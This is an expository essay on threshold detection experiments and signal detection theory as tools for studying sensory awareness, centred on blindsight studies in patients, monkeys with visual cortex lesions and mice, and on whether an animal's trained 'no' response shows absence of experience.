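# Threshold detection experiments as a measure of sensory awareness in animals

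## What a detection task measures and why animals make it hard

In a threshold detection experiment, researchers present a stimulus so weak that the subject notices it on some trials and misses it on others. After each trial, the subject answers whether there was a stimulus. Such experiments belong to psychophysics, the branch of psychology that relates the physical strength of a stimulus to how an observer perceives it. Gustav Fechner founded the field in nineteenth-century Germany. He tested people, but neuroscientists now run the same kind of experiment on monkeys, crows and other animals, often to record from neurons while the animal answers.

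Near-threshold stimuli are useful because the same intensity gets a "yes" on some trials and a "no" on others, so the answer changes while the stimulus does not. When the subject is a person, they seem to experience a faint light on the "yes" trials and none on the "no" trials. Comparing the two kinds of trial therefore looks like a way to study sensory awareness. It is much harder to say whether the comparison still works for a monkey that learned its answers for juice. That depends on what exactly happens in a trial and what the resulting numbers measure.

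### One trial and its four outcomes

Van Vugt, Dagnino and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold for conscious report*, used a typical version of the detection task with monkeys. The monkey fixes its gaze on a point on a screen. On half of the trials, a faint circle about as wide as a thumb at arm's length appears for 50 milliseconds. The other half are blank trials, in which nothing appears. The monkey then waits 450 milliseconds before answering, a delay meant to prevent reflexive eye movements. It answers "yes" by looking at the place where the circle was, and "no" by looking at the reject dot, a smaller grey circle elsewhere on the screen.

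Two kinds of trial and two answers make four outcomes:

| | Answer "yes" | Answer "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus shown | Hit | Miss |
| Blank trial | False alarm | Correct rejection |

A monkey that looked at the circle's position on every trial would score 100% hits even if it never saw the target. Blank trials reveal this strategy because the monkey would also look there when no target was present, which counts as a false alarm. The monkeys in this study had false alarms on only about 5 to 10% of blank trials.

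To find the threshold, the experimenter varies the intensity of the stimulus and plots the percentage of "yes" answers against it. This psychometric curve is usually S-shaped. It is low for stimuli too weak to notice, high for obvious ones and steep in between. The experimenter picks a point on the steep part as the threshold by convention, since nothing in the curve marks one percentage as the place where seeing begins. Van Vugt and colleagues picked two points, the contrasts at which the monkeys detected 40% and 80% of the circles. They called stimuli below the lower point difficult, those above the higher point easy and those in between intermediate. The 80% point fell at a contrast between 2.5% and 7%, depending on how far from the centre of gaze the circle appeared.

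### Sensitivity and criterion

A hit rate alone is a poor measure of how well an observer sees, because it depends on both how good the evidence is and how much evidence the observer wants before answering "yes". Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such decisions, separates the two.

The theory assumes that every trial, blank or not, produces some internal signal in the observer, and that this signal varies from trial to trial because nervous systems are noisy. Over many trials, the signal strengths form one bell curve for blank trials and another, shifted upwards, for stimulus trials. With a weak stimulus the two curves overlap, so a middling signal could have come from either kind of trial. The observer sets a cut-off and answers "yes" whenever the signal exceeds it.

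Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in units of their standard deviation. The criterion, written c, is the position of the cut-off, counted from the midpoint between the two centres. Neither is directly visible, but the answers are enough to recover both:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, and z(0.8) is about 0.84, because 80% of the curve lies below the point 0.84 standard deviations above its centre. The formulas can be derived by placing the centre of the blank-trial curve at 0, the centre of the stimulus curve at d′ and the cut-off at k. The false-alarm rate is the share of the blank-trial curve above k, so z(false-alarm rate) = −k. The hit rate is the share of the stimulus curve above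 k, so z(hit rate) = d′ − k. Subtracting z(false-alarm rate) from z(hit rate) gives d′. Adding them, halving the sum and changing its sign gives k − d′/2, the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between the two centres.

A monkey with 80% hits and 5% false alarms has z values of 0.84 and −1.64, so d′ is about 2.5 and c is about 0.4. A positive c means that the observer is cautious and requires more evidence than it would with a cut-off at the midpoint. If the same monkey, shown the same circles, relaxed its cut-off until c was −0.4, its hits would rise to 95% and its false alarms to 20%, while d′ would stay at 2.5. Three quarters of the misses would become hits although the evidence was no better.

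Bias also affects percent correct. In his teaching notes, *Sensitivity and Bias*, Georgeson imagines doctors who spot 80% of tumours on X-rays and wrongly flag 20% of healthy X-rays, and a machine that spots 98% and wrongly flags 38%. Both are right 80% of the time, but the machine is better at telling the two kinds of X-ray apart (its d′ is 2.36 against the doctors' 1.68). Its strong bias towards "yes" (c of −0.87) lowers its percent correct to the doctors' level.

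The same confusion affects thresholds when experimenters calculate them from the hit rate alone. Georgeson cites an experiment on motion perception by Raymond and Isaak, in which first showing a moving pattern greatly raised the "threshold" for seeing motion in the same direction and greatly lowered it for the opposite direction. A shift in readiness to give one answer would alone produce this pattern, by making correct answers less frequent for one direction and more frequent for the other. Georgeson thinks this is the most likely explanation.

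The usual formulas assume that both curves are normal and equally wide, which may not be true. The theory also does not explain where the criterion comes from. Georgeson points out that the mathematics does not require d′ to reflect the senses and c to reflect attitude.

### Comparing "seen" with "not seen"

Most laboratory work on awareness holds the stimulus fixed, sorts trials by whether the subject reported perceiving it, and looks for what differs in the brain. *Consciousness Under the Spotlight* credits this contrastive approach to the psychologist Bernard Baars. Researchers use it to look for the neural correlate of consciousness, which *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* defines, following Francis Crick and Christof Koch, as the minimal neural mechanisms jointly sufficient for a particular conscious percept. Researchers can make a stimulus go unnoticed in several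 ways, such as following it at once with a masking image or showing the two eyes conflicting pictures. Presenting the stimulus near the threshold of detection is among the simplest because it needs no second image. Van Vugt and colleagues compared hits and misses at identical contrast within each of their three bands of difficulty.

The comparison controls for the stimulus well but for the subject much less well, partly because of the criterion. *The act of detecting a stimulus contaminates measures of conscious experience* (Sánchez-Fuenzalida, Jungerius and colleagues, 2026) describes a person in a dark room who presses a button whenever a faint light appears. The experimenter then introduces a large fine for every missed light. The person presses more often, so hits and false alarms both go up, but sensitivity stays the same. A group of consciousness researchers disagreed about whether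 the person now sees more lights or just presses more. Two in three thought that the person would not experience the light more often, and one in four thought that the fine would definitely change the experience. Signal detection theory can't settle the question, because a shift in c may come from a change in how things look or in how the observer responds.

The same team tried to settle it by experiment, with 505 people. On some trials participants answered "present" or "absent" to a faint striped patch; on others they turned a mouse wheel until a second patch matched the contrast of what they had just seen. People answered "present" more often when the fine for misses was five times the fine for false alarms, when 90% of the trials in a session contained a patch, and when a small dot drew their attention to the right place just beforehand. When the team modelled the matching data, only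 the dot changed how strong the patch looked. The fine and the higher frequency of patches changed how willing people were to reproduce any patch at all. The team reports that these non-perceptual effects on matching went away once the detection trials were no longer mixed in, which is a weakness of the method. Still, the experiment is decent evidence that some shifts in "yes" answers happen without a change in experience, at least for simple patches of this kind.

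### Detecting without acknowledging

Detection, report and awareness are different things. A subject detects a stimulus if its behaviour differs reliably between stimulus trials and blank ones, so that d′ is above zero. A smoke alarm detects smoke in this sense, and one could calculate its d′ and c. A report is a response that expresses how things seem to the subject, and awareness is their seeming that way. In an ordinary adult with good eyesight the three nearly always occur together, which is why a "yes" in a detection task is so easily taken as evidence of all three.

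People with blindsight can respond accurately to stimuli they say they do not see. Damage to the primary visual cortex (V1), the main entry point for vision in the cortex, leaves people with a region of the visual field in which they report seeing nothing. Yet some of them, when pressed to guess, can point to a light in that region or name the direction in which it moved far more often than chance allows. The method used to show this came from animal research, as Weiskrantz (1996) recounts in *Blindsight revisited*. It was a forced choice, in which a stimulus is always present and the subject must indicate where, when or which it was. Weiskrantz describes one much-studied patient, G.Y., who had lost his left V1 in a road accident at the age of eight. G.Y. had four keys, two for the direction in which a spot moved, guessing if necessary, and two for whether he had any experience of it at all.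 As the contrast of the spot fell, the share of trials on which he claimed any experience dropped sharply, but his answers about direction stayed good, even on the trials where he claimed none.

Sceptics had proposed that patients were detecting light scattered into the healthy part of the visual field. Weiskrantz answered this using the natural blind spot, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Patients do not detect a light confined to that spot, but they reliably detect the same light in the blind field just around it, so scatter cannot be the explanation. Another objection, that patients see dimly but are too cautious to call it seeing, is harder to rule out. Georgeson calls "were you aware of it?" a biased yes/no task, and a high criterion in that task would look just like blindness. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* collects studies in which blindsight seemed to disappear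 when patients could answer on a four-step scale from "no experience" to "clear experience". In *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing*, all eight patients reported at least occasional vision or some other sensation in the blind field, four of them on more than a tenth of trials. However, LeDoux, Michel and Lau (2020), in *A little history goes a long way*, point to work showing that blindsight differs in kind from ordinary weak vision, since patients detect stimuli worse than their forced choices would predict.

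For a detection experiment, it is enough to accept the weaker claim that people can respond correctly to stimuli they do not acknowledge seeing, which nobody seriously disputes. A patient's honest "no" does not settle whether some experience remains on those trials.

In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995), the philosopher Ned Block distinguishes phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is experience itself, what it is like to see red or to be in pain. A state is access-conscious if its content is available for reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. Block puts the least weight on speech because he wants to allow that animals without language, such as chimpanzees, have access-conscious states. The information that guides a blindsight patient's guess is not access-conscious, because the patient can't reason from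 it or act on it unprompted.

As a case of access without experience, Block imagines a "superblindsighter", a patient who learns to prompt himself so that knowledge of what is in his blind field comes to mind, though he insists that he has no visual experience of it. Block doubts that any such person exists. His example of experience without access is someone deep in conversation who notices at noon that a pneumatic drill has been pounding outside for some time. On Block's account, the person heard the drill all along but gained access to the noise only at noon. Many philosophers reject that reading, and others doubt that the two kinds of consciousness ever occur separately. But if Block is right, a subject's "no" could correctly report a lack of access to a stimulus that the subject did experience.

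### Teaching an animal to answer

A human subject can learn the task from one sentence: press this button if you see a light and that one if you don't. That instruction links each button to whether the subject sees the light. A trainer can't give a monkey that instruction, so the trainer uses rewards to teach it the two responses.

The trainer starts with stimuli that no healthy animal could miss. Responding to the stimulus earns a drop of juice. When there is no stimulus, a different response, such as looking at a reject dot or pressing another panel, earns the juice. Wrong answers earn nothing or lead to a short wait. Over many trials the animal learns to give the first response to obvious stimuli and the second to blank trials. The trainer then lowers the intensity until the animal begins to make mistakes. The separate response for "absent" is useful because an animal that sits still might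 have missed the stimulus, or it might be bored, uninterested in the juice or half asleep, whereas an animal that chooses the reject dot is at least taking part.

The trainer, though, has rewarded the monkey for matching the screen. The experimenter knows whether a circle appeared but not what the monkey experienced. With near-threshold stimuli, a monkey can therefore report its experience correctly and get no juice, either by looking at the reject dot when it didn't see a circle that was there or by reporting a circle it seemed to see on a blank trial. The scheme teaches the animal to put its cut-off for saying "yes" where it earns the most juice. If half the trials are blank and both correct answers earn the same reward, the best place is the midpoint, c = 0. If hits earn more than correct rejections, the animal does better by saying "yes" on weaker evidence. The people in the button-pressing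 experiment were fined only temporarily and already knew what "present" meant, whereas a trained animal has learned what its answers mean only from the reward scheme.

People doubted that behaviour could reveal animals' experience long before these tasks existed. LeDoux and colleagues quote the Victorian physiologist David Ferrier, who warned that a rabbit's cry when someone pinches its foot "may be merely a reflex phenomenon". An eye movement made after a delay to one of two learned targets is clearly not a reflex. But blindsight raises the doubt in a new form, which LeDoux and colleagues credit to Weiskrantz. People sometimes perceive and act without consciousness, so an animal's appropriate response to a visual stimulus does not by itself show that the animal consciously sees it. A monkey's trained "yes" might be more like G.Y.'s guess about direction than like his answer about experience.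 If so, even its access consciousness would be in doubt, as well as its phenomenal consciousness.

Suppose a monkey looks at the reject dot on a trial when the circle did appear. The circle may have produced no experience, or one too dim for the monkey to risk a drop of juice on. Or the monkey may sort trials by a signal unrelated to experience, and would give the same answers whether or not there was anything it was like to see the circle. The response, hit rate, d′ and c are the same in all three cases. G.Y.'s "no" was informative because he showed with his other keys, on the same trials, that he had detected the spot. For an animal's "no" to count as "I did not see it", the animal would similarly have to answer "no" to stimuli that its other responses showed it had detected, without ever having been rewarded for answering "no" to those stimuli.

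## Monkeys with damaged visual cortex that answer "nothing there"

Weiskrantz called the four-key test of G.Y. the commentary key paradigm because two of the keys let the patient comment on a choice he had just made. An animal could in principle have a commentary key too, but it would need one response that depends on the stimulus, such as touching where a light appeared, and an independent response that classifies the trial as "light" or "no light".

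Twentieth-century experiments on monkeys showed that some vision survives the loss of V1, which late nineteenth-century physiologists had doubted. LeDoux and colleagues recount that in 1967 Weiskrantz and Nicholas Humphrey described Helen, a monkey with damage to the visual cortex on both sides who still blinked at visual stimuli and reached for them. Helen eventually found her way around so well that Humphrey thought any observer would have taken her sight for almost normal. But she could not recognise faces or food, and her behaviour did not show whether she had any experience of the things she reached for.

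*Roots of blindsight* (2004), a historical review, credits Alan Cowey's doctoral work in the 1960s with showing that monkeys' sensitivity in the affected part of the visual field keeps improving for months after surgery, and that this recovery depends on sustained practice. Forced-choice tests reveal the residual vision in monkeys, as they do in patients. Age at the time of damage also matters. *Preserved extrastriate visual network in a monkey with substantial, naturally occurring damage* (2019) notes that monkeys that lost V1 on one side at two months old kept more vision. *Direction of motion discrimination after early lesions of striate cortex* (Moore, Rodman and Gross, 2000) treats it as established that both humans and monkeys with V1 damage can detect and locate bright targets in the affected region.

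### The localisation task and the blank-trial task

In "Blindsight in monkeys" (*Nature*, 1995), Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig tested three macaques that had lost V1 in one hemisphere to surgery. Each hemisphere handles the opposite half of the visual field, so a monkey without its left V1 has an affected right field and a normal left field, and serves as its own control. Cowey and Stoerig also tested monkeys with intact brains for comparison.

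*Blindsight in Monkeys, Lost and (perhaps) Found* (Allen-Hermanson, 2010) describes the localisation task. The monkey starts a trial by touching a square in the middle of a touch-sensitive screen. A light then flashes briefly in one of the four corners, and the monkey earns a reward by touching that corner. A light appears on every trial, so this is a forced choice, and a monkey that saw nothing would be right about a quarter of the time. The monkeys without V1 on one side were right on more than 90% of trials, even when the light fell in the affected field.

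In the blank-trial task, the monkey again earns its reward by touching the light, but on some trials no light appears. On those trials, the correct response is to touch a large white square that stays on the screen throughout, on the normal side. According to Weiskrantz, the monkeys learned this rule with lights in the normal field only. The experimenters then presented probe lights in the affected field to see whether the monkeys would treat them as lights or blanks.

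Monkeys with intact brains touched the light wherever it appeared and the white square when there was no light. The operated monkeys did the same for lights in the normal field. When a light appeared in the affected field, they touched the white square and almost never the light, although touching the light would still have earned the reward. The same monkeys had easily found similar lights in the localisation task, and Cowey and Stoerig concluded that the monkeys had blindsight.

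Two years later, Cowey and Stoerig (1997), in *Visual detection in monkeys with blindsight*, varied the brightness of the lights and found that sensitivity in the affected field was lower by 0.3 to 1.5 log units, so a light there had to be 2 to about 30 times as intense for the monkey to find it. Above that level the monkeys located the lights almost perfectly, so faintness alone does not explain why all three touched the blank square for lights well above threshold. Cowey and Stoerig also trained the monkeys to respond one way to a single light and another way to a pair. When one light of a pair lay in the affected field, two of the three monkeys consistently responded as if only the other light were there.

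*Aware or unaware* (2002), by Stoerig, Zontanou and Cowey, extended the comparison to a monkey and four men with cortical blindness. The patients, who could say whether they saw anything, showed a similar gap between finding a light and classifying it. This makes the monkeys' behaviour look more like blindsight, but it does not show that the blank response means the same thing in both species, because the monkey learned it only from rewards.

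### Did the monkeys simply fail to notice?

The monkeys had no blank response in the localisation task. The argument for blindsight therefore depends on the assumption that if the monkeys were unaware of a light in the blank-trial task, they were also unaware of it in the localisation task. Kelly and Mole (2006), in *On The Demonstration of Blindsight in Monkeys*, reject that assumption. They think the monkeys may have seen the lights consciously when they only had to touch them, but failed to notice them in the harder blank-trial task.

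Kelly and Mole argue that the blank-trial task puts a heavier load on working memory than the localisation task. The rule in the localisation task is "touch what flashes", while the rule in the blank-trial task is "touch what flashes, but if nothing flashes, touch the white square". They argue that a heavier load makes attention more focused, so the animal processes less of what happens away from the centre of its attention. They then argue that unattended things often fail to reach consciousness. The best-known evidence is the experiment in which people counting basketball passes fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit. On this account, a monkey could have conscious vision on both sides but miss a light more easily in the affected field.

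The early experiments made this more plausible because most of the lights, and the white square, appeared on the normal side, which gave the monkey good reason to attend there. Later experiments spread the lights more evenly, as Kelly and Mole acknowledge, so their objection came to depend on working memory. One of the human findings they use for that step seems to count against it, at least as Allen-Hermanson describes the finding. People reading names were more distracted by pictures of faces when they also had to remember a hard series of numbers, which suggests that a memory load makes attention less selective.

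Allen-Hermanson agrees with Kelly and Mole that the two tasks do not prove blindsight, but he thinks blindsight is still the better explanation. His main reason is anatomical. Spatial attention in macaques, as in people, depends heavily on the parietal cortex, towards the top and back of the brain. Monkeys with parietal damage have trouble directing attention, while monkeys with damage to V1 behave more like blindsight patients. People whose attention is impaired by parietal damage can often recognise an object but can't point to it. Monkeys without V1, by contrast, locate a flash accurately but fail to recognise a piece of fruit or a model snake in the affected field, even though a snake should attract a monkey's attention.

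This is a good reply to the claim that the surgery damaged the monkeys' attention, but Kelly and Mole's objection doesn't require that claim. If the signal from the affected field is weak, a monkey with healthy attention might miss it when the task is demanding and detect it when the task is easy. Ruling this out requires the monkey to both find the light and classify it on a single trial.

The difficulty is in the training, as Stoerig pointed out to Allen-Hermanson. Suppose a monkey has learned to pull a lever when a light flashes. Rewarding it for pressing a "no light" button after the same flash will weaken the lever response, and the animal may reasonably conclude that the game has changed. Allen-Hermanson's solution is to put one answer inside the other:

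1. A monkey with an intact brain learns to touch a green square if anything flashed, on either side, and a red square if nothing did.
2. The flashes become Xs and Os, and the squares now have an X region and an O region. The monkey learns to touch the region of the green square that matches the shape.
3. Surgeons remove V1 on one side, and the experimenters flash an X in the affected field.

A monkey that consciously sees the X should touch the X region of the green square. One that fails to notice it should touch the red square, choosing between X and O at random. One with blindsight should touch the X region of the red square, identifying the shape while classifying the trial as blank. The training has to come before the surgery, because a monkey that had already lost V1 might learn a different rule, "green for a light on the left, red for everything else", and behave the same way.

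The test's weak point is that the monkey never learns to choose between the regions of the red square, so the test depends on the habit carrying over from the green one. A monkey that touched red at random might have blindsight but not realize that the shape mattered there, so a positive result would be far more informative than a negative one. Allen-Hermanson suggests that lights just below the threshold of awareness, or magnetic stimulation that briefly disrupts V1, might make surgery unnecessary.

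### The same lights in the same session

Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, did not address the single-trial problem but removed most of the other differences between the two tasks. They criticized the 1995 design on four grounds. First, the white square was on the screen in only one of the tasks, and it may have attracted the response itself, because monkeys without V1 on one side almost always look first at whatever stands out in the normal field. Second, Cowey and Stoerig ran the tasks months apart. Third, the number of places where a light could appear differed between the tasks, which could have biased the answers. Fourth, Cowey and Stoerig did not test faint lights in the normal field, although ordinary vision near threshold can also produce a gap between finding a light and detecting one.

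Yoshida and Isa trained two Japanese macaques on a forced-choice task and a yes/no task, then removed the left V1 by suction. Right after surgery, the monkeys located targets in the affected field at close to chance. Their accuracy recovered to above 90% and was stable after about eight weeks. The main tests came well over a year later. In the forced-choice task, a spot appeared in one of two places and the monkey had to look at it. In the yes/no task, the same spot appeared on 30% of trials. The rest were blank, and the monkey earned juice on those by keeping its gaze still for 700 milliseconds. The monkeys did both tasks in the same session.

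The table gives the scores of monkeys T and A, in that order. Hits are trials on which the monkey looked at the correct place.

| Where the spot appeared | Forced choice: correct | Yes/no: hits | Hits predicted from forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal field, bright | 100% / 99.5% | 98.7% / 99.6% | 100% / 99.0% |
| Normal field, near-threshold | 83.3% / 91.2% | 70.0% / 83.9% | 66.6% / 82.4% |
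| Affected field, bright | 93.8% / 92.4% | 50.6% / 58.3% | 87.6% / 84.8% |

The prediction in the last column allows for lucky guesses. A monkey that identifies the spot on 87.6% of forced-choice trials and guesses on the rest, getting half of those right, will be correct on 93.8% of trials. In the yes/no task, it should look at the spot on about 87.6% of the trials that contain one. With near-threshold spots in the normal field, both monkeys did about as well as predicted. In the affected field they fell far short, treating close to half of the spots as if nothing had appeared. The gap remained when Yoshida and Isa varied the proportion of blank trials to separate sensitivity from readiness to answer "yes".

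These results weaken the attention objection but don't refute it. The yes/no rule is still the more complicated of the two, but if the extra load were the problem, it should also have made the monkeys miss near-threshold spots in the normal field, and it didn't. Defenders of the objection would have to say that a memory load specifically suppresses signals that bypass V1. *Informative Cues Facilitate Saccadic Localization in Blindsight Monkeys* (2017) also found, as its title indicates, that such monkeys locate targets better when a cue gives them useful information beforehand, which suggests that they can use attention in the affected field.

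Monkeys in this experiment answered "no" by holding still, which is less convincing than touching a white square because they might also hold still when undecided or uninterested. Yoshida and Isa checked for indecision by looking at when eye movements began. Only 1.3% began in the second half of the 700-millisecond response window, so running out of time to decide probably doesn't explain the misses.

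### What the blank response meant to the monkeys

Touching the white square may not have meant "I see nothing", even if the monkeys noticed nothing they would classify as a light. They had learned to touch lights, and to touch the square when there was no light, only from examples in the normal field. A flash in the affected field might have produced an odd, shapeless impression, quite unlike the lights that had earned them rewards. With only two responses available, the monkey might well have chosen the square as the closer match. On this reading, touching the square means "unlike the stimuli I was rewarded for", which is compatible with some experience.

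The blindsight patient G.Y. said of some fast-moving stimuli that he did not see or sense anything but "knew" that there was movement and in which direction. Other patients report a feeling that something is happening, without shape or colour. A patient with such an impression who had only "light" and "blank" to choose from could choose either.

The best evidence on this comes from *Are hemianopic monkeys and a human hemianope aware of visual events* (2012), a follow-up that used the original procedure with three of the original monkeys and measured how long they took to touch the white square. They still classified targets in the affected field as blanks, with rare exceptions, but took longer to do so than on true blanks. They made the same movement in both cases, so the target must have affected them before they responded. The researchers interpret this to mean that the monkeys knew something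 had happened but did not perceive it as a light. The monkeys also classified moving targets as blanks. Patients most often report some kind of awareness when a stimulus moves fast, so the monkeys' "blank" may include cases in which a patient would claim to be aware. This is a guess, because awareness in patients depends on speed and contrast, which may not have been comparable.

The slower responses do not prove that the monkeys experienced anything. The researchers also tested a man who was blind in half of his visual field and who said after each reach whether he had been aware of the target. Even when he said he was unaware of it and guessing, he was faster when he guessed right than when he guessed wrong. Unseen stimuli can therefore affect the timing of a response, and either a vague impression or unconscious detection would be expected to cause this kind of delay.

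The idea that the monkeys merely sorted by resemblance fits Yoshida and Isa's data less well. Their monkeys could earn juice by looking at spots in the affected field, over sessions totalling 6,043 trials for one animal and 4,452 for the other. They therefore had ample opportunity to learn to respond to spots that merely looked unfamiliar. They still failed to respond to many spots that they could locate in forced choice.

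The monkeys' yes/no sensitivity was nevertheless above chance, and Yoshida and Isa offer two explanations. The monkeys may have guessed successfully without any awareness, or they may have had the feeling, reported by human patients, that something was happening. Yoshida and Isa lean towards a complete absence of awareness because their spots were static. In human patients, the gap between forced-choice and yes/no performance appears with static stimuli and disappears with moving ones, which are the kind that produce the feeling. But this argument extrapolates from humans to monkeys on the point in dispute, and Yoshida and Isa accept that the experiment can't decide between the two explanations.

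*Visual instrumental learning in blindsight monkeys* (2021) uses no blank response. Monkeys searched a screen with their eyes for a hidden area, and a visual cue signalled that they had found it. They learned the location even when the cue appeared in the affected field, but they kept searching after it appeared there, whereas they stopped after a cue in the normal field. No one had trained them to treat affected-field cues as absent, so the resemblance reading applies less well here. The cue could guide learning without convincing the animal that it had found the area, which is as consistent with a weak or uncertain impression of the cue as with no impression at all.

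### How signals get past the damaged area

A monkey without V1 can find a light only if visual information reaches the rest of the brain by another route. The retina sends fibres to ten targets, and Weiskrantz notes that the fibres bypassing the main pathway to V1 outnumber those of the auditory nerve by five to one. Researchers have concentrated on two routes. One runs through the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes, and then through the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus, to the higher visual areas of the cortex. The other runs through the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), the part of the thalamus that normally relays signals to V1. Most LGN cells die after V1 is lost, but some survive and connect directly to higher visual areas.

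Disabling the superior colliculus in monkeys without V1 has confirmed that it matters for blindsight. The pulvinar's role was more controversial, according to *Dissecting the circuit for blindsight to reveal the critical role of pulvinar* (2019). Some anatomists thought the pulvinar could contribute little, because the part that receives input from the colliculus hardly overlaps with the part that projects to the higher visual areas. Cowey and Stoerig favoured the surviving LGN cells. The case for the pulvinar has since grown stronger. *The nature of blindsight* (2022) reports that in two macaques, inhibiting the pulvinar and blocking its input from the colliculus each reduced performance on blindsight tasks. This doesn't rule out a role for the LGN, and patients may differ in which connections survive.

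The higher visual areas also keep responding. *Visually Driven Activation in Macaque Areas V2 and V3* (2009) found activity in these two areas, which come next after V1, when stimuli fell in the affected field. Stimulating only the normal field did not produce this activity, so the signals were not coming from the healthy hemisphere. Activity in V2 and V3 is evidently not enough to make a monkey answer "light".

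Recent work on mice complicates the assumption that losing V1 causes the "nothing there" answer. Bhatla, Cheong and colleagues (2026), in *Acute requirement for the hippocampus in putatively conscious vision*, trained mice to run on a ball through a virtual scene. The mice earned water by running to the right target when targets appeared on the right and in the centre, and by running to the central target when it appeared alone. After the team removed the left V1 by suction, 14 of 16 mice mostly ran to the centre even when there was a target on the right. The team then showed the right target alone, and eight of the 14 ran right significantly more often, after correction for each mouse's bias towards that side.

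This resembles the monkeys' pattern, but the mice reported a blank by running to a central target that they could plainly see, which may have drawn them away from a faint target on the right. Bhatla and colleagues tested this by dimming the right target for mice with intact brains until they too ran to the centre. When the dim target appeared alone, those mice did no better than on blank trials, unlike the mice without V1. Bhatla and colleagues think this makes competition between the targets an unlikely explanation, but say that other conditions might still reproduce the effect. They also concede that the two kinds of trial used different stimuli. Yoshida and Isa had made a similar criticism of the 1995 experiment.

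The team then compared ways of disabling V1. Removing it by suction also killed many cells in the LGN. A toxin that killed V1 cells but largely spared the LGN had very little lasting effect on the mice's choices. Temporarily silencing V1 with a drug, however, abolished responses to the right target, including the blindsight-like ones. The team infers that a mouse brain can compensate for losing V1 if the LGN survives. Silencing the hippocampus, a region known mainly for its role in memory, produced blindsight-like behaviour, but permanent damage to it alone had no effect. After permanent damage to both V1 and the hippocampus, five of seven mice acted blind, but only two of those five showed blindsight-like behaviour, which is weak evidence that the hippocampus has a role in conscious vision.

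The LGN result is more directly relevant to the monkeys, because Yoshida and Isa also removed V1 by suction, and monkeys lose LGN cells after such surgery as mice do. In human patients, the LGN on the damaged side had shrunk by 34% on average. If primates are like mice in this respect, the monkeys may answer "nothing there" as much because of damage to the LGN as because of the missing cortex.

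## Signal detection theory and the meaning of a missed stimulus

The evidence for blindsight, in monkeys as in people, is that subjects do well on forced-choice tests but answer "no" on detection tests. Most researchers infer that unconscious information guides the choices, but a subject with weak, conscious vision and a high criterion for answering "yes" would produce the same results.

This objection is older than blindsight. Phillips (2021), in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, describes how, in 1898, Boris Sidis showed people stimuli too dim or too far away to make out. They complained that they couldn't see the stimuli but guessed what they were more often than chance would predict. Sidis concluded that people have a second, hidden self that perceives what the waking self cannot. Detection theorists later gave a simpler explanation, that the subjects saw the stimuli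 weakly and were unwilling to call it seeing.

### One observer in two tasks

Suppose an observer answers "yes" on 16% of trials with a faint light and on 2% of blank trials. The z values of these rates are −0.99 and −2.05, so d′ is about 1.06 and c is about 1.5. This observer misses 84% of the lights. If half the trials are blank, they are right 57% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

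Now give the same observer a forced choice, in which the light appears in one of two time intervals and they must say which. They no longer need a cut-off. They can compare the two internal signals and pick the interval with the stronger one. The signal from the interval with the light comes from a curve centred on d′, and the other signal comes from a curve centred on 0, each with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between the two signals is d′ on average. Its standard deviation is √2, because the variances of independent quantities add. The observer is right whenever the difference is above zero, so

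proportion correct = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the reverse of z and gives the proportion of a standard bell curve below a given point. For a d′ of 1.06, this is Φ(0.75), or about 77%. The observer picks the right interval more than three times in four for lights that they deny on 84% of yes/no trials. The internal signal is equally strong in both tasks, and nothing in the calculation depends on whether it is conscious.

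Percentages therefore can't distinguish blindsight from caution, but comparing d′ across tasks might. The experimenter can calculate d′ from the forced-choice score, using d′ = √2 × z(proportion correct), and compare it with the d′ from the yes/no task. If one signal drives both tasks, the two values should agree however cautious the observer is. If forced-choice d′ is clearly higher, caution alone can't explain the misses.

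The test assumes that both curves are normal and equally wide, and that the criterion stays fixed during the yes/no trials. It also assumes that in the forced choice the signals in the two intervals are independent, and that the observer has no preference for either interval and forgets nothing about the first while waiting for the second. When these assumptions fail, a mismatch is weak evidence about blindsight. Phillips points out that the first study of the rule, in 1981, found a mismatch, and that a 2008 review of the literature found little reason to accept the rule in general.

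Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, respond that some of these failures may come from poor estimates of d′ in the yes/no task, where the stimulus curve is often wider than the blank curve. To correct for this, the experimenter can get the observer to use several criteria in turn and plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for each. The shape of the resulting line, called a receiver operating characteristic (ROC), shows the relative widths of the two curves. The experimenter can then replace d′ with Da, which divides the distance between the two centres by a kind of average of the two standard deviations (the root mean square). Da equals d′ when the widths are equal, and when they differ the forced-choice formula still holds with Da in place of d′.

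### The comparison in G.Y.

Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey ran this test on the patient G.Y. in a 1997 paper, *Is blindsight like normal, near-threshold vision?* As Michel and Lau describe it, the two sensitivities agreed in his intact field and in normally sighted people tested for comparison. For static stimuli in his blind field, however, his forced-choice sensitivity was higher than his yes/no sensitivity, even after the √2 correction.

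A second paper, from 1998, supports the sceptics in two ways. First, G.Y. was extremely cautious in the yes/no task, where his criterion (c) was 1.867, compared with close to zero in the forced choice. Someone with a d′ of 1 and that yes/no criterion would answer "yes" to about 9% of stimuli and 1% of blanks, yet pick the right interval 76% of the time in a forced choice. Second, the gap in sensitivity disappeared when the stimuli moved. Azzopardi and Cowey themselves thought that, for moving stimuli, G.Y.'s blindsight amounted to using different criteria in the two tasks.

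The 1997 result therefore rules out the simple sceptical account, but only for static stimuli. The patient, G.Y., has taken part in a very large number of such experiments, and Phillips is unsure how representative G.Y. is. Two other patients with V1 damage almost always reported seeing, with only moderately cautious criteria of about 0.3 and 0.4.

### The comparison in monkeys

The hit rates that Yoshida and Isa recorded in their two macaques, like percent correct, depend on the animal's criterion as well as its sensitivity. Monkey T's forced-choice score of 93.8% in the affected field converts to a d′ of about 2.2. A cautious monkey with that d′ would respond to only about half the spots in the yes/no task, as monkey T did, if it made false alarms on about 1.5% of blank trials. That false-alarm rate is plausible, since monkey T made false alarms on 1.9% of blanks when the spots were bright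 and in its normal field. The predicted hit rate of 87.6% did not take the criterion into account.

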